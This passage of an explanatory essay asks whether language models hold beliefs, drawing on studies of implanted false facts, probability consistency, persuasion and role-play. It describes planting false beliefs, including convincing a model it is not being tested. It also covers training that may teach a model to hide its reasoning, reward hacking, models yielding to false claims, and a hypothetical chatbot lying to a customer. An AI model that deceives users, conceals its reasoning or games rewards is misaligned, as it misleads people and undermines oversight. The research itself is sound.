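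Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they planted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. If any single direction in the activations distinguished planted falsehoods from real knowledge, the probe had a good chance of finding it.

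The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The result for the later events is less impressive, because the model had never learned what really happened, so there was no contrary knowledge for a probe to find. The three missed claims about earlier events matter more, because the original training data contradicted them.

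The researchers caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. The planted claims included true ones, which should have stopped the probe from merely detecting generated text. But the generated documents often presented their claims as surprising, and the probe appears to have relied partly on features that distinguish the normal from the unusual. A person may remember a shocking headline differently from a fact learned at school, yet believe both. The probe also used a feature that responds to hypothetical situations, such as a snail crawling round the moon. This is more worrying, because a model that represents a claim as a "what if" may not take it to be true.

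### One model for any claim

Document training requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model to adopt any claim placed in a tagged part of its prompt. Researchers could then, for example, try to convince the model that it was not being tested and see how it behaved.

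The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims and many documents about them. Each training example put a claim in the tag, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. They then tested the model on claims that were not in its training data. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on a claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

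The model often used a claim as if it had always known it. When the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. But it was easier to talk out of a claim than models trained on a single claim were. After a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the model still maintained it in 47% of conversations. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claim in about 90% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so it seems mostly to have been following the tag.

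### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, to stop the model from citing the prompt. They rewarded responses that treated the claim as true and never mentioned the tag, including in the model's written reasoning. This raised the belief rate further, matching single-claim training on some tests. The share of claims that survived two rebuttals also rose to 55%.

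However, the model could earn this reward in two ways. It could come to believe the claim, or it could keep treating the claim as an instruction and learn not to say so. Suppose that, before this training, a model that believed a claim would leave out its source 90% of the time, while one that was only following the prompt would leave it out 20% of the time. Leaving out the source would then be 4.5 times as likely if the model believed the claim. If training raises both figures to 95%, the omission is equally likely either way, and we can no longer use it to tell which kind of model we have.

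Training a model against a measure of belief can easily go wrong, as it did in some of Sutradhar and Roger's early attempts. In one, the model got a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by giving almost no reasoning. They tested the final model on different kinds of question from those used in training, which helps, but they say that training against one of their measures still makes the results harder to trust.

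They therefore looked for evidence in the activations, which they had not rewarded directly. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words the model may be more likely to produce. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words just after the tag were words like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After document training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the model no longer seemed to mark the false claims as false.

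This is encouraging, but training may have weakened the signal as well as changing what the model took to be true. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the original model averaged 1.74 such words and the trained models only 0.31 to 0.34. If so, finding few such words for the false baking temperature is weaker evidence that the trained models take it to be true.

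### Belief, or likeness to other knowledge

Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. Their measure, belief depth, compares a planted claim with what the model learned in its original training. If the model believed that cakes bake at 350°F, there would be a strong case that it also believed a planted claim that passed every test. But the planted claim could match the model's ordinary knowledge perfectly and still not be a belief if that knowledge is itself something less than belief.

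The tests show more than a resemblance to belief, because the model uses 450°F to write oven software and estimate a maintenance budget. The shop's cached delivery charge was never used in this way. An interpretationist like Dennett could reasonably say that the model believes the claim, as long as attributing that belief predicts many of its answers, and more than the alternatives do. A representationalist would want to know whether the model stores the claim in a form it can use in reasoning, and the results for the 8-billion-parameter model leave some doubt about that.

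The 40,000 documents described cakes that nobody had ever baked, so they carried no information about how to bake real ones. The claim the model learned from them could still be about real cakes and ovens. If the model already had states about both from its original training, the new claim could be a false combination of those states, much as someone can form a false belief about Paris from a forged guidebook.

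A planted claim should also affect what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) as a good thing. The model then praised reward hacking even under hostile questioning. Learning to do it still led to bad behaviour elsewhere, which should not have happened if the model really saw nothing wrong with it. Other documents linked reward hacking to ethical reasoning that judges actions by their consequences, and the model used such reasoning much more often after it learned to hack rewards. The researchers suggest that the first set of documents may have been too small to override what the model had learned from far more text.

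Even if a planted claim had influenced later learning in every expected way, it would only have been more like the model's other knowledge. To find out whether that knowledge is belief, researchers also have to study claims that nobody planted and check whether a model's answers about them are consistent across conversations.

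## A chatbot's answers across many questions

Suppose a chatbot reads a patient's details and puts the chance of chronic kidney disease at 30%. In a second conversation, someone gives it the same details and asks whether to test the patient, given that everyone with a risk of at least 20% should be tested. In a third, someone gives it the details and offers it a bet on the diagnosis. If the 30% expressed something like a belief, the chatbot should recommend the test and judge the bet by a 30% chance of disease. If its answers don't fit that figure, it may have written "30%" only because that was a plausible thing to write.

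Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for this kind of consistency in nine language models. They gave each model 500 cases from each of three domains:

| Domain | What the model reads | What it doesn't know | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's details from a US health survey | Whether the patient has the disease | Whether to test the patient |
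| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one player sees it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | A description of two versions of an experiment | Which version had the higher average result | Which version to study further |

Smolin and Wilder wrote sixteen prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, a rating or a range. In another, they asked for a plain decision. In the other twelve, they described the decision in three ways, each with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. The three descriptions should lead to the same choice when the threshold is the same. For the 20% threshold, for example, they told the model to test the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as testing a healthy one, or offered a bet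 that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains points on average when 4p is more than 1 − p, which means when p is more than 0.2.

### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has a single hidden number, z, for each case. It lies between 0 and 1, and they read it as the model's degree of belief. They don't look for it in the activations. They infer it from the answers, assuming that the probability a model reports will equal z on average. For the yes-or-no prompts they use this formula:

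`logit(chance of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)`

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so its logit is −1.39. Smolin and Wilder fit α and β separately for each prompt and require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. α and β determine the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If β is large, the model's answers change sharply around that value.

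Suppose a prompt tells two models to test anyone with at least a 20% risk, and both are equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2. The first has a β of 3 and the second a β of 0.5:

| Hidden number (z) | First model says yes | Second model says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 67% |

Anyone who knew z could predict the first model's decisions quite well, but would often be wrong about the second.

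Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas to about four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones much lower.

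For the strongest models, predictions also stayed accurate on domains and kinds of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formulas. A single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent test. They could still have had a degree of belief, since people are also more cautious about bets. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may have one but use an inconsistent scale to turn it into decisions.

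Interpretationists ascribe beliefs to a system if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational believer, and these results support doing so here. They also measure how well such predictions work, which McCarthy's criteria for a good scheme of beliefs did not. In a blog post, Wilder adds that predictability is not enough, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. The prediction has to come from beliefs that would lead a rational agent to act that way. This is one reason for requiring β to be positive. A model that became less willing to test patients as their risk rose could be perfectly predictable, but not by treating its risk estimate as a belief.

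However, a very simple program could pass the kidney test by calculating a risk from the patient's age and blood pressure and comparing it with the threshold set in the prompt. Its sixteen answers would agree almost perfectly, yet few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist can reply, as with the sprinkler program, that we could predict its answers just as well from its code. The program also handles only one subject, while the language models were similarly consistent about werewolves and survey experiments, and nobody can predict their decisions by reading their weights. The breadth of the results therefore matters as much as the high scores.

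A representationalist doesn't have to accept even this broader result as evidence of belief. The number z is part of the researchers' formula, and nobody has shown that anything inside the models corresponds to it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Sixteen answers that agree probably have a common cause, but it might just be the patient's details, which every prompt repeats and the model may process similarly each time. A representationalist would want researchers to find a state inside the model that carries the estimate, and then change it. If raising the estimate made the model more likely both to test the patient and to take the bet, the case for belief would be much stronger.

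### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models' answers, which the sixteen prompts never did, and they chose answers that should have been among the hardest to change. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so that people normally keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They tried to persuade models that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

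Each model first rejected the false claim. The researchers then pressed the model for up to twenty turns without giving any evidence about the claim. They appealed to trust between the user and the model, questioned whether a language model could know anything, used its earlier concessions against it and criticised how it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it affirmed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

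They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Appeals to trust | Enough to make all eight give way | Some models resisted them |
| How they resisted | With firm denials and evidence, usually for 3 to 8 turns | Some rejected the premises of the arguments and held out longer |
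| In the end | Every model gave way on at least one path | Every model gave way on at least one path, some only after sceptical arguments and criticism of how they argued |

The models may not have usually given way, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, counted even one failure as enough, and didn't report how often failures happened. They tested no people, and they didn't look inside the models, which might have been going along with the user. They also didn't test whether less central claims would have been easier to dislodge. They conclude that these five claims lacked the protection we would expect of core beliefs under these conditions, not that the models have no core beliefs. A claim that isn't a core belief can still be an ordinary belief. For example, most people would readily stop believing that a friend lives in Germany if someone told them the friend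 had moved.

It also matters whether a model affirmed the false claim or only suspended judgment. In 1641, René Descartes persuaded himself to doubt simple arithmetic by imagining that a powerful being might be deceiving him. Nobody concludes from this that he had never believed that two and three make five. A model that suspends judgment about 2 + 2 after a long sceptical argument may be doing something similar. Affirming that 2 + 2 = 5 is harder to explain this way. A good follow-up would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation, to split a restaurant bill. If it added correctly, it had probably accepted the false sum only for the sake of the argument. If it repeated the error in the bill, the change would have extended beyond the argument.

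The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. A person can answer many separate questions consistently and still give in to a persistent friend. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested are also newer than any that Sokol and colleagues tested, so we can't assume they would give in as easily.

### What would hold the belief

While one user persuades a chatbot that the Earth is flat, the same weights may be generating answers for thousands of other people that say it is round. If the weights are the believer, they believe both claims. It seems more natural to say that something changed its mind in that one conversation.

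An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton supports this. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, she thinks you have a belief only if you can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's fixed weights can't respond to evidence during a conversation, but its activations can. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs even if its weights store no standing beliefs. Kai was in the reverse situation when he wasn't thinking about snails, with a standing belief but no occurrent one.

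Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* also ties our conversation partner to a particular conversation. Chalmers identifies it with a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the conversation from the step before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his reasoning at length. Chalmers argues that our conversation partner isn't a machine, because a company can process each message in a conversation on a different machine. He argues that it isn't the weights either, because they do nothing until a machine runs them. He compares his account with the view that your memory and psychology, rather than your body, make you the same person over time.

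Chalmers says that threads have quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has one about the flat's shape, and a thermostat could presumably have one about the temperature.

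Congdon objects that using the term "quasi-belief" avoids the interesting question, since the term could apply even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. But avoiding that question is useful when people want to discuss something else. Two doctors who disagree about whether machines have beliefs can agree that a chatbot quasi-believes a patient is ill, and discuss whether the chatbot is right.

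Congdon's more serious objection is that a prompt telling a model to play a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once, although the thread continues. Congdon thinks a state so easily reversed is better described as a prediction of what a villain would say. Perhaps the believer is the character, which need not make it unreal. *The Lord of the Rings* can move its readers, but Frodo can't answer them, whereas a chatbot responds to what its user has just said. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* therefore describes such a conversational partner as virtual, like the shopping basket on a website, rather than fictional.

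Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the particular conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, begin reasoning five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times from each opening. The opening typically explained about half the variation in the answers to the same case, so the answers depended on more than the weights and the case. For example, answers about one Werewolf player might cluster around 0.6 after one opening and 0.3 after another.

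The share of variation explained by the opening doesn't show how much of a model's belief comes from the conversation. If all 25 answers were between 0.29 and 0.31, the opening could explain half the variation and still hardly matter. A related test used some of a model's answers to predict others. The predictions were usually better when both sets of answers followed the same opening, but answers that followed a different one still helped. The weights therefore seem to give different conversations a similar starting point, and a model's own reasoning can then move it in different directions. It makes sense to ascribe a general opinion to the model and a more specific one to the conversation, much as we might distinguish what a committee's members tend to think from what they decided at a particular meeting.

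### Whether a model believes Darwin's lines

In the villain example, the model's words clearly change, but it is less clear whether anything else does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this question using ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. They wrote false claims that each character would have believed. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. For comparison, they wrote false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

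They put Llama 3.3 70B into these roles in several ways. The lightest methods used a prompt or a set of biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, trained it to follow a written description of the character and then to describe itself as that character. They compared these methods with training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

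A linear probe scored how true the model's activations made each claim look, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they checked whether it reasoned from such claims:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
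|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers measured its rise in truth score on different claims, ones that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

The fine-tuned model played its roles convincingly, but its truth scores barely changed. When challenged about the aether, it backed down in character, saying as Darwin that it was no physicist. The real Darwin might have said the same, so backing down isn't always a sign of disbelief. But the fine-tuned models kept defending 65% of true claims that their characters would also have accepted, so modesty alone doesn't explain why they backed down elsewhere. They behaved more like an actor who can improvise Darwin's lines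 without sharing his false beliefs.

This partly answers Congdon. A prompt can reverse what a model says without reversing much else, and models given their role only by a prompt stood by the character's false claims even less often than the fine-tuned ones. So even someone who judges only by behaviour has little reason to say the character has a quasi-belief in the aether. Open Character Training is a harder case, because the model defended such claims and used them in reasoning. On some measures, it also came to treat modern truths as less true if the character would have rejected them. This makes it more reasonable to say that training has changed what the model takes to be true.

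Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for these measures and acknowledge the usual doubts about what a truth probe detects. Their two kinds of evidence support each other, but only modestly. The fine-tuned models stood by about 27% of claims with a fairly high truth score and 7% of those with a fairly low one.

### Three verdicts on chatbots

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls his dispositionalism a form of superficialism because it leaves out neurons and the details of a program. He compares belief to being an extravert. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she enjoys parties, but someone with a different brain and the same tendencies would be just as much an extravert.

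Schwitzgebel also imagines inventing the word "schmelieve" for creatures who act, think and feel like believers but have different internal machinery. If one friend believes that your trousers are hideous and another schmelieves it, you would soon want a word for what they have in common, because you could use it to predict how both will react. He thinks "believe" already has this meaning.

Since he counts experience as part of belief, he thinks a machine with no experiences could at best be an in-between case. But he expects people to need a way of talking about such machines, so he introduces "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked, relies on it where relevant, rarely denies it, draws obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing so unless it gets contrary evidence. In March 2025, he judged that models generally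 fell short. In one answer, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named both iron and cobalt as the element two places to the right of manganese. He thought models came much closer on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models meet some of these conditions on harder questions too. The models that Sokol and colleagues talked out of basic facts failed the last condition in those conversations. But on Schwitzgebel's account, dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and twenty turns of determined pressure may not be a normal situation.

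He expects the asterisk to disappear in practice. Suppose a robot nurse left some pills in a drawer yesterday and someone has since moved them. If the robot goes to the drawer and asks where they are, people will say it thought the pills were there. He is probably right about how people will talk, but that wouldn't show that the robot met today's standard for belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious because they think belief also requires the right dispositions to act. They don't think a model needs a body for this, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Their best examples are coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent may split a job into parts, write code, find that a test has failed and change its plan. It is natural to say that the agent believes there is an error in a certain file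 and wants to fix it.

Several things weaken this case. An agent gets its goals from the user, often starts each session with no memory of the last, and may respond to influences that don't add up to a consistent set of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change an answer. One reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits Chalmers's threads and the branching test. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve that goal. This could explain why a model might tell an insistent user that the Earth is flat, but it could also explain almost any other contradiction, so it needs separate evidence of what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, though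 they expect representationalists to settle it more easily because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

The earliest and most sceptical of the three verdicts came from Murray Shanahan, whose "Talking About Large Language Models" first appeared in 2022. He warned against using words like "believes" and "knows" too freely. He pointed out that a model may predict which word usually follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. He also thought that a bare language model could not have beliefs in the full sense because it had no way to check its words against the world, a worry related to the grounding objection. He accepted "believes" and "knows" as convenient shorthand, and thought they might eventually apply literally to systems with more contact with the world.

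In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character. People could then use everyday psychological words for the character without assuming that the underlying model had the same states. Their example was a chatbot that says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. It had apparently never settled on an object, although its character said it had. A model that first writes its choice in private notes could avoid this problem if it can still read them later.

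The evidence from role-play supports Shanahan's later position better than his first. It suggests that models can mark a claim as false while a character asserts it, which is more than knowing which words usually come next. But it also shows why a character's assertions aren't reliable evidence of what the model believes.

### When a false answer would be a lie

Quasi-belief is enough for predicting what a chatbot will say. If a chatbot's other answers suggest that it puts a patient's risk at 30%, a doctor can expect it to recommend a test under a rule with a 20% threshold, whether or not it has a belief in any deeper sense. She can predict this without agreeing with the estimate. To rely on the recommendation as medical advice, she would also need evidence that the estimate is accurate, because a model's answers could all be consistent and still be wrong.

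A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and liars usually also intend to deceive. Suppose an insurer would rather not pay for tests, and its chatbot tells a customer that his risk is 5%. If the chatbot's decisions and reasoning in the same conversation all fit a risk of 30%, and it gives the lower figure only when that would save the insurer money, there is a good case that it quasi-believes the risk is 30% and is trying to make the customer believe it is 5%. This is enough reason for the customer to distrust the chatbot and for the insurer to change its instructions. If its other answers are scattered between 2% and 60%, the 5% is more likely to be an error.

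Some tests of lying, such as the MASK benchmark, assume that researchers can find out what a model believes and compare it with the answer the model gives under pressure. The comparison can go wrong if the two answers come from different conversations. The insurer's chatbot might answer 30% to one person and 5% to another because it reasoned differently each time. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that a model that contradicts itself in different contexts may have adopted different beliefs, in which case a lie detector that assumes one fixed belief would mislead us. Researchers would be safer inferring the chatbot's belief from the conversation in which it gave the false answer.

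Even then, the chatbot might not deserve the blame that a human liar would. On Schwitzgebel's view, a chatbot without experiences is at most an in-between believer, so there may be no definite answer to whether it told the customer something it believed was false. The customer would have been misled either way and could reasonably blame the insurer.
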